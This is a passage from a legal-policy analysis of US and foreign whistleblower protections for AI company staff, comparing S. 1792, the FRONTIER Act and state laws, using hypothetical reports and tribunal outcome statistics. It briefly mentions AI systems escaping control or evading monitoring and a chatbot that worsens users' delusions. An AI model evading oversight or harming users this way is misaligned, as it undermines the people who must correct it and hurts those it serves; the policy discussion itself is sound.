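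Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase, so that the bill would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger from AI regardless of how the company had responded. They write that no other federal whistleblower law contains such a condition, and that courts would need years to work out what it means. They also argue that whistleblowers would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that an employer could cite any response, "however cosmetic", as a defence.

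This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects workers who reasonably believe that the conduct they report is an AI violation. They would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. A cosmetic response should not defeat a claim if a reasonable engineer would have recognized it as cosmetic. The harder case is an engineer who warns Congress about a flaw without knowing that management has already arranged to fix it. A court would then have to decide whether a reasonable engineer would have asked first.

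The phrase was probably deliberate, since Sen. Coons's office also describes the bill as covering failures to respond to substantial dangers in its press release *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Gitau and colleagues allow that the phrase may have been a harmless drafting choice.

The condition has a reasonable defence. AI developers' testers deliberately try to make a model explain how to build weapons or deceive its users, and the company then tries to remove or block that behaviour. Without the condition, an employee might claim protection for sending outsiders confidential results about a problem the company had already fixed. The condition also gives the company a chance to act and gives the recipient something to investigate.

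But the ordinary danger test already deals with most of this. If a company has really fixed a problem, the problem is no longer likely to hurt anyone, and likelihood is one of the *Chambers* factors. If the aim is to give the company the first chance to respond, New York's method is better, because employees must tell a supervisor first only if they are going to a public body. Congress should probably delete the phrase, or at least apply it only to reports made outside the company.

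### The defence bill amendment

On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted an amendment to S. 4784, the annual defence authorisation bill, according to the Congressional Record on govinfo. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections "nearly identical" to those in S. 1792. They think the amendment has the best chance of reaching a vote because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass.

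They also praise the amendment for adding contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", which means it was available for consideration, not that senators had rejected it. Senators submitted more than 230 amendments to the defence bill that day, and most amendments of this kind never get a vote.

### The House proposals

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire independent auditors.

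Section 113 of the draft would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees or contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. Its remedies, including double back pay, are much like those in S. 1792, but it has no category for reports of danger. The companion to S. 1792, which Obernolte had sponsored a year earlier, did include that category.

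Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, considers the framework the best federal one for AI safety yet proposed, but calls its lack of effective whistleblower protection a serious defect. Bullock thinks Section 113 adds little because state laws already protect reports of violations, including in California, where most of the relevant employees live. But Bullock considers a flawed provision slightly better than none, and reports that Trahan's office might be willing to improve it.

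The criticism is right about danger, but section 113 would not be entirely redundant. It would protect independent contractors, whom California's general whistleblower statute does not cover, and double back pay would give companies more reason not to dismiss someone.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte put forward in July, keeps much of the draft's regulation of frontier developers but drops section 113. The 74-page bill does not forbid retaliation or mention whistleblowers.

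The bill would require the Commerce Department to set up a confidential channel through which developers and members of the public could report "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model. An employee could presumably use it as a member of the public. But the official in charge would have to review only the developers' reports, with review of public reports left optional, and nothing would stop the company from dismissing an employee it identified as the source of a report.

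This channel also covers only events that have already happened. The bill creates a separate channel for catastrophic risks that have not yet caused harm, but only large developers can use it. An employee who believes next month's release will be a disaster could not use either channel.

The bill would require the largest developers to give independent auditors access to records and staff. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. Auditors would therefore be useful people for a worried engineer to talk to, but the bill would not protect an engineer whom the company punished for being frank with them. Adding the danger category from S. 1792, and listing auditors among those who can receive reports, would make the audits more informative.

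### Effects on state danger categories

Congress can *preempt* state laws, meaning it can stop states from enforcing them. S. 1792 has no preemption clause, so employees could probably use it alongside state law. Both House proposals have a preemption clause.

The draft Great American AI Act would place a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It exempts generally applicable laws, so New York's section 740 and section 15 of the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which cover employers in every industry, should survive. The danger categories in California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 are more likely to be blocked because those laws apply only to frontier developers.

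Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, however it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. This approach may help whistleblowers, because a company can obey a ban on retaliation without changing how it trains or tests a model, so the ban doesn't regulate development in any obvious sense. The developer's best reply is that SB 53 is a single package and that Congress meant to replace all of it, since section 113 also deals with whistleblowers. If a court agreed, a safety researcher in San Francisco would lose state protection for reports of danger and gain federal protection only for reports of breaches.

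The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or the disclosure of information about catastrophic risk. The clause does not mention whistleblower law, and it applies to what developers disclose and report, not what their employees do. It also preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers.

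State danger categories should therefore survive the FRONTIER Act, though a developer could argue that they don't. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes the clause as "aimed at" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, and makes no exception for their whistleblower provisions. A sentence in the bill saying that states can still protect whistleblowers would remove the doubt.

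SB 53's breach category would be more vulnerable under either proposal. If California could no longer enforce SB 53's rules for developers, a company might argue that there were no rules left to violate.

### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Reports protected | Progress | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Violations of federal law, failures to respond to danger, security lapses | Referred to a Senate committee in May 2025 | None |
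| Defence bill amendment | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Submitted in June 2026 | Depends on the final defence bill |
| Great American AI Act | Violations of federal AI law | Discussion draft, June 2026 | State laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Proposed in July 2026 | State duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

S. 1792 has gained a seventh sponsor, Senator Elissa Slotkin, but in May 2026 the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed the bill's referral to committee as its last action. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing AI models after the Hugging Face incident.

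Vincent describes a bill on Pentagon AI contractors that Senators Banks and Gillibrand introduced in October. The bill would help whistleblowers mainly by giving them more violations to report.

Like S. 4631, each of these bills will lapse if it has not passed by early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Objections to a danger category

S. 1792 has attracted little open opposition. Bullock and Arnold found no substantial industry pushback in mid-2025. They also note that some commentators who are usually wary of regulation, including Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had reacted favourably to SB 53 when it still protected reports of "critical risks". The most developed objections to danger categories come from the business groups that opposed the later version of SB 53.

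Those groups called the wording subjective, but Gitau and colleagues point out that the phrase in S. 1792 has three decades of case law behind it. This answers the objection well for public health and safety, since an employer can look up what kinds of warning have succeeded. It is a weaker answer for national security, which the law for federal employees does not mention, and it doesn't help with "appropriately respond" at all.

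Breach categories can be uncertain too. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999. It was not clear at first whether Napster was legal, and by the time courts had decided, new services worked slightly differently. Lower courts found those services legal until the Supreme Court intervened in 2005. For years, an employee of such a company who had to name a violation could only have guessed whether there was one.

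Under S. 1792, judges and juries would not review a company's decision to release a model. That answers another objection a company might raise, that they are badly placed to second-guess such decisions. Bullock and Arnold stress that the bill imposes no safety practices and does not keep products off the market. A company that thinks its engineer is wrong can release the model anyway, as long as it does not punish the engineer for a reasonable warning.

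The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" weakens that answer because it gives a jury reason to consider whether management handled a risk properly. Companies want to avoid that kind of second-guessing, so deleting the phrase would have some benefit for employers as well as whistleblowers.

A more serious objection is that whistleblowers could leak trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold think S. 1792 keeps those secrets from competitors because it protects danger reports only if workers make them inside the company or to appropriate officials.

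That addresses the concern about competitors, but only part of the concern about leaks. Congress has 535 voting members, each with an office, and the bill does not require a secure channel even for details of how to make a weapon or break into a company's systems. Employees could be required to send only these details through a secure government office, as LawAI suggests. That would reduce the risk of leaks and leave employees free to tell any member of Congress that the danger exists.

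Gitau and colleagues, by contrast, would also protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This would help an employee whom officials ignore, but it makes the objection about leaks much stronger. If Congress adopts the idea, it should protect public warnings but not the publication of dangerous technical details.

### The three test reports under S. 1792

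Suppose that Congress passes S. 1792 as introduced, and that an employee of a private developer takes each report to a member of Congress.

Report A, about the model that helps untrained users with a dangerous pathogen, should qualify. The test results and the release date make the danger specific, and dropping a planned safeguard is a good example of a failure to respond. The company would probably say that its remaining safeguards are enough, so the employee would need evidence that they are not, such as tests in which users got past them. Unlike SB 53, the bill would protect a marketing employee who had seen the same results.

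The bill would probably not protect Report B, the claim that current training methods will eventually produce AI systems nobody can control. Bullock and Arnold expect that it would not cover reports of "highly speculative future harms". Unlike New York's law, the bill covers "any failure" to respond, not only the employer's, so an employee could write about the whole industry. But it is hard to say what an appropriate response would be, and the company could cite its spending on safety research. The security category would not help either, because it covers technology that a person might acquire, not a model escaping by itself.

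The CAISI scientist would have a better chance with a narrower report about one model, especially if it covered the company's decision to keep using that model.

In Report C, the danger from the chatbot that worsens delusions is specific and may already be harming people. The bill does not require a single incident with dozens of victims, so it would protect the San Francisco employee whom SB 53 leaves out. The dispute would be over whether the company had responded adequately. If it had added a warning message and a helpline link, the employee would need a reasonable basis for thinking this was not enough, such as figures showing that users were still getting worse. A company that had built the chatbot into a common commercial product might also try to rely on the exclusion for embedded AI.

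None of the three reports would qualify under section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft, because the company has broken no law. The FRONTIER Act would not protect them either. If it became law without S. 1792, the employee would have to rely on the federal contractor statutes or whatever state law remained.

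## How much regulation still matters under a danger category

The table compares the main danger categories in force or before Congress, along with California's general whistleblower law, which covers only breaches. The last three columns give the likely result for Report A (a model that helps untrained users with a dangerous pathogen), Report B (training methods that will eventually produce uncontrollable AI) and Report C (a chatbot that worsens delusions), if the employee reports to a permitted recipient.

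| Law or bill | Breach needed? | How severe and how near | Who is covered | Who may be told | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, section 43B | No | Any danger to one person; "likely" if still to come | Employees, agency staff, some contractors | Employer; regulators and others on stricter conditions | Probably | Doubtful | Probably |
| Ireland, Protected Disclosures Act | No | As in Britain | Workers, subject to the "function" exclusion | Much as in Britain | Probably | Doubtful | Probably |
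| France, Sapin II | No | Any threat to the general interest; no time limit | Current and former staff, applicants, shareholders, contractors | Company or outside authority; press on conditions | Probably | Possibly | Probably |
| US federal employees, section 2302 | No | Substantial, likely and reasonably near | Most civil servants | Anyone, unless the information is secret | Probably | Unlikely | Only with a link to government conduct |
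| US contractors, sections 4701 and 4712 | No | As for federal employees | Employees of contractors and grantees | Congress, listed officials, company staff who handle misconduct | Probably | Unlikely | Probably, unless the danger must relate to the contract |
| New York, section 740 | No | As for federal employees, and generally to the public at large | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Supervisor, then a public body | Probably | Unlikely | Probably |
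| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | No | Substantial and specific | Employees | Government agency, supervisor, senior officer, board member | Probably | Unlikely | Probably |
| California, SB 53 (Illinois's SB 315 is similar) | No | Specific; more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney General, federal authority, managers, some colleagues | Probably | Unlikely | No |
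| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | Not relevant | Employees | Government agency, managers, colleagues who can investigate | No | No | No |
| S. 1792 (bill) | No | Substantial and specific, with a failure to respond | Current and former employees, contractors | Congress, regulators, law enforcement, company | Probably | Unlikely | Probably, if the response was inadequate |

The table leaves out the two House proposals, which would protect none of the three reports.

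### The case that regulation no longer matters

Report A probably qualifies in every row except the one that requires a breach. That supports the claim that a danger category makes the amount of regulation in an industry irrelevant, since workers can report the danger itself.

A worker can rely on a danger category without pointing to any rule. According to Thompsons, one British worker, Mrs Capeling, had to show a genuine and reasonable belief that someone's health or safety was in danger, but did not have to name a legal duty. Tribunals sometimes use the danger category even when a breach category might apply. In *Cameron-Peck*, an employee had reported the bullying of staff. According to BDBF's *Employees who report bullying and harassment of other staff*, the employment tribunal treated this as a report of danger to health or safety rather than of a broken legal obligation. Teresa Chambers,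 the Park Police chief, won her job back after an appeal that relied on danger to the public and alleged no violation of law.

A danger category also continues to protect whistleblowers after deregulation. New York's section 740 still covers reports of dangerous releases that the RAISE Act no longer bans, and general state whistleblower laws should remain in force even if the federal government blocks state AI safety rules.

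Under a danger category, a worker can have a legal ground for protection even if no law has been broken. But the worker still has to show that the belief in the danger was reasonable, find a permitted recipient and produce some facts, and regulation helps with each of these.

### Standards as evidence of a reasonable belief

In Britain, whether a worker's belief is reasonable depends on the source and reliability of the information, the seriousness of the problem, and the worker's position and expertise, according to literature reviewed in *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*. Speculation is not enough. A written standard helps because the worker can compare what is happening with what should happen.

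The standard a whistleblower cites doesn't have to be binding. When Chambers compared a patrol of two officers with the recommended four, the Federal Circuit treated the reduction as the specific cause of the danger and didn't ask whether any rule required four. Her supervisor had also acknowledged that changes in police staffing could affect traffic safety, which helped show that her belief was reasonable.

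The recommended number was not enough by itself to protect Chambers's disclosure, since she also knew that accidents had increased. It was not essential either, because the Board later protected her remarks about drug dealers and drunk drivers, although she had not compared the patrols concerned with a recommended level.

A standard is probably most useful when nobody has been hurt yet. Braga, the body armour designer, could compare real mines with the Army's design brief. Ruth Etzel had no such comparison when she warned about lead poisoning, and she lost because she identified no specific action the government should have taken. A published standard setting out what the agency should do, and by when, would have given her a specific action to cite.

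Two New York cases about COVID are also weak evidence that regulation still matters. The court accepted the danger in *Lawlor*, where the employee alleged breaches of pandemic rules, but not in *Cueto*, where the rules had expired. The evidence is weak because vaccines had arrived in the meantime, so the danger had shrunk too.

### Safety frameworks and test results as benchmarks

AI developers' published safety frameworks could serve the same purpose as the recommended patrol. If a company finds, in its own tests, a capability that it described as dangerous in its framework, it will struggle to argue that no reasonable employee would have been worried. The framework is an admission by the employer, like the supervisor's remark about staffing.

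Test results make the danger more specific. In its 2008 *Chambers* decision, the Federal Circuit cited the Board's view that the law does not protect reports of an "ill-defined peril" that involves no "particular person, place, or thing". An evaluation tests a particular model on a particular task and often includes a success rate.

In Report A, the employee can still judge the company's conduct against the safeguard it planned and then dropped, even though the company has broken no published commitment.

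A safety framework is a flawed benchmark because the developer writes it. The developer can set a lenient threshold, word it vaguely or revise it before a difficult release. It can then cite its compliance as evidence that the model is safe, so a framework may help the employer more than the employee.

An employee can still argue that the threshold itself is wrong, and Braga won protection for such an objection. But the employee needs evidence from outside the framework, which could come from other developers' frameworks. If three companies treat a test result as dangerous and a fourth does not, an employee of the fourth has a good basis for concern.

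A benchmark from an independent body would be harder to dismiss. Suppose CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute published the level of help with pathogens at which it would advise against releasing a model. Staff could cite that level even if companies were free to ignore it. Companies would also cite it whenever a model scored just below it, so a badly chosen level could make some real dangers harder to report.

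### Expert disagreement

Experts disagree about AI risk far more than about contaminated food. An employer may therefore argue that a whistleblower's belief in a danger can't be reasonable if leading researchers reject it.

That argument should usually fail. The American test is whether a disinterested observer *could* reasonably agree with the employee, not whether most would. British law is at least as forgiving. The barrister Daphne Romney notes in *Whistleblowing and Victimisation* (2023) that the employee need only believe that the information *tends* to show a danger. If respected researchers share the employee's belief, it is hard to argue that no reasonable researcher could hold it.

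The employee's expertise matters here, as it did for Chambers. A software engineer who warns about a pathogen has no relevant experience and would do better to rely on a report by the company's biologists than on their own judgement.

Expert disagreement is a bigger problem for the rest of the case. Even if the belief is reasonable, the law may require the danger to be likely, specific or both, and a court that hears respected experts on each side may conclude that the risk is speculative. In Report A, the experts are likely to disagree about how much the model adds to what an amateur could already find. A test comparing people with and without the model can narrow that disagreement. Report B concerns systems that nobody has built, so no test can narrow the disagreement about it.

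In a heavily regulated industry, regulators have usually already decided much of what counts as dangerous. A food worker who finds bacteria above a published limit doesn't need to convince a judge that the limit is sensible. An employee at an AI company who has no standard to cite may have to prove that a capability is dangerous, probably with expensive expert witnesses.

### A regulator with a remit

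Regulation also gives workers someone to tell, such as Britain's prescribed persons. The 2025 review covered these bodies' annual reports for the five years to March 2022. Public administration, health and financial services accounted for 96% of the qualifying disclosures. One body dominated each sector: the tax authority in public administration, the Care Quality Commission in health and the Pensions Regulator in financial services.

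The review warns that these figures are incomplete and inconsistent, especially those from the Pensions Regulator. They don't show that other sectors have fewer dangers, or that workers there would report more if they had a regulator. But having an obvious place to report probably makes some difference. The review also found that technology had no specific prescribed person, and that whistleblowers often had trouble working out whom to contact. An employee of an AI company in London who turns to the Health and Safety Executive has this difficulty.

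Vandekerckhove and William (2020) note in *Making whistleblowing work for society* that a tribunal judgment in a whistleblower's favour does not address the original problem. Someone else has to do that, and in an unregulated industry there may be nobody with the power to act. California's Attorney General, for example, lacks the power to act on lawful dangers reported under SB 53.

Ganz and Koch think that having an agency able to act on reports is as important as legal protection for whistleblowers. They also want the agency to have technical AI expertise and to meet deadlines for replying. The EU Whistleblower Directive, for instance, requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch think potential whistleblowers stay silent mainly because they expect nothing to happen. If they are right, few people may report dangers in an industry without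 an effective regulator, even if a danger category protects them.

A government can designate a recipient for danger reports without creating a large body of rules. Britain could make the AI Security Institute a prescribed person. LawAI favours a designated office or hotline in the United States, and points out that the federal whistleblower statutes for railways and road transport already direct agencies to set up reporting processes. But LawAI thinks the natural choice would be whichever agency already collects safety information from developers, and such an agency exists only if some other rule or programme has given it that job.

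### Records that prove the danger

British and Irish law protect only workers who disclose facts, and American courts give little weight to predictions without supporting facts. Reporting duties help workers by making companies write the facts down.

Such records matter most after a dismissal, when the worker has lost access to the company's systems. Participants in the British review said claimants often left relevant documents behind, and some of the literature it covered described employers withholding or destroying evidence. A report the company has filed with a regulator is much harder to lose. It also shows when the company knew of the danger, which can help connect the dismissal to the employee's warning.

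The new American AI laws will produce only some of the records that staff need. A duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours creates evidence of accidents, but Report A is about a release that hasn't happened. Report C describes harm already under way, but worsening a user's delusions isn't one of the incidents that SB 53 lists. The EU's duties to test models and assess systemic risk are more useful for Report A because they create records before release.

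A danger category could make companies with no duty to test more reluctant to do so, because staff could use alarming results to support a protected report. This effect may be small, since most developers have good reasons to test their models anyway. A legal duty to test helps because a company can't then lawfully skip a test to avoid creating the evidence.

The number of rules still matters under a danger category, but much less than under a breach category, because the worker doesn't need a violation. A few kinds of rule still matter a good deal. For the tester in Report A, a recognised test for help with pathogens and an agency responsible for the results could decide the case, while even a large number of duties about advertising or accounting would do little.

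Report C depends least on such rules, since the company already has data on its users, while Report B would gain the most. If regulators agreed on a test for whether a model evades monitoring, a researcher could warn that particular models were failing it instead of giving a general warning about training methods.

### What the outcome figures show

If regulation made no difference, workers who report danger should win about as often in lightly regulated industries as in heavily regulated ones. The main studies of whistleblowing claims don't test this, but they do show how whistleblowers fare overall.

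Vandekerckhove and William collected employment tribunal cases in England and Wales from 2015 to 2018 that included a whistleblowing claim and reached at least a preliminary hearing. They wrote their study for a parliamentary group that wants to replace the current law, but they explain their method clearly and publish their full tables.

The barrister Joseph England broke down the official tribunal statistics for 2020–21 in *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’* (2023). The 2025 government review used the same kind of statistics for a longer period and classified each outcome as for or against the employee.

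For *Are whistleblowing laws working?* (2021), Feinstein, Devine and colleagues searched for decisions in 37 countries on behalf of the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that represents whistleblowers. For Britain and the United States, which had the most cases, they used a one-year sample.

| Source | What it counted | Employee's success rate |
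|---|---|---|
| Vandekerckhove and William | 603 cases that reached a preliminary hearing or beyond | 12% (72 cases) |
| Official statistics, in Joseph England's breakdown | All outcomes of whistleblowing claims, 2020–21 | 3% won at a hearing |
| 2025 review | All outcomes, April 2014 to March 2021 | 38% "in favour of the employee" |
| Feinstein and colleagues, Britain | 224 cases in one year | 14% (31 cases) |
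| Feinstein and colleagues, US federal employees | 65 decisions on the merits in one year | 11% (7 cases) |
| Feinstein and colleagues, all 37 countries | 379 decisions on the merits | 21% (80 cases) |

The figures differ mainly because the sources count different things. The 3% figure is low partly because most claims never reach a full hearing. The conciliation service Acas settled a third of them, and workers withdrew another 28%, probably mostly because they had settled. About a quarter of the claims that went to trial succeeded. The review's 38% almost certainly includes many settlements counted as good outcomes for the employee. Some may have been, but employers also settle weak claims to save legal costs.

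Settlements make a similar difference in the United States. Feinstein and colleagues report that in 2018, the federal agency that handles many private-sector complaints found illegal retaliation in fewer than 3% of its formal decisions. When settlements are counted, nearly 20% of whistleblowers obtained something. The table's figure for US federal employees leaves out 35 cases that they lost on procedural grounds. With those included, they won 7 of 100.

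More recent British figures are no better. Halborns' *More whistleblowing claims, zero success* reports that none of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded in the second quarter of 2025–26. One quarter is too short to establish a trend.

None of these sources gives separate success rates for reports of danger and reports of breaches. Vandekerckhove and William came closest by recording the type of wrongdoing in each judgment. They found that by 2018 criminal offences were almost as common a concern as danger to health and safety, but they did not publish outcomes by type. *Public Concern at Work publishes whistleblowing review*, an article on the website of the legal directory Chambers, gives a 12% success rate for claims from 2011 to 2013. It ranks work safety as the second most common subject, after discrimination and harassment, but does not give success rates by subject either.

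These figures therefore cannot show whether workers who report danger do better or worse than those who report breaches. The type of claim may well matter. *Fairly and justly?* (William and Vandekerckhove, 2021), a later statistical analysis of the same tribunal cases, found that whistleblowing claims fared worse when the worker also claimed discrimination, as 41% did. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison between reports of danger and reports of breaches.

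Even that comparison could be misleading. Many British reports of danger probably come from hospitals, care homes and other heavily regulated workplaces, where the worker could also have cited a rule. If those claims often succeeded, the rules might be the reason. The strongest claims may also be the most likely to settle, so they would be missing from the judgments that researchers study.

A danger category doesn't make cases easy to win. Britain and the American federal government both have broad ones, but whistleblowers in both systems still lose most of the cases that judges decide. Many lose for reasons unrelated to the category. Vandekerckhove and William looked at 66 cases in which the whistleblowing claim succeeded and the worker had also claimed unfair dismissal. In nine of them, the tribunal rejected the dismissal claim.

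Legal representation may matter too. In the same study, workers with weaker representation than their employer won 6% of their cases, while those with equal representation won 16%. Lawyers may prefer to take strong cases, so their help may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is still a bad sign for AI staff, who are likely to face well-funded companies and to need expert evidence on points that no standard has settled.

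Individual cases show that a worker can win without alleging a breach, and *Chambers* is the clearest example. But it is a poor test of whether regulation matters, because Chambers could cite a recommended staffing level and a rise in accidents, which is much of what regulation normally provides. A better test would be a successful claim about a lawful danger in an industry with no standards, regulator or required records. None of the decisions discussed here fits that description.

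The 2025 review tried to collect data that could answer the question. It gathered 6,784 tribunal documents and used a generative AI model to extract the grounds of each claim, the outcome and the tribunal's reasons. The researchers checked the model's answers against 25 cases they had read themselves, found too many errors and abandoned the analysis. They did this research around the end of 2023, and current models would probably do much better. A new attempt should also record the industry, so that researchers could compare claims based only on danger between heavily and lightly regulated industries.
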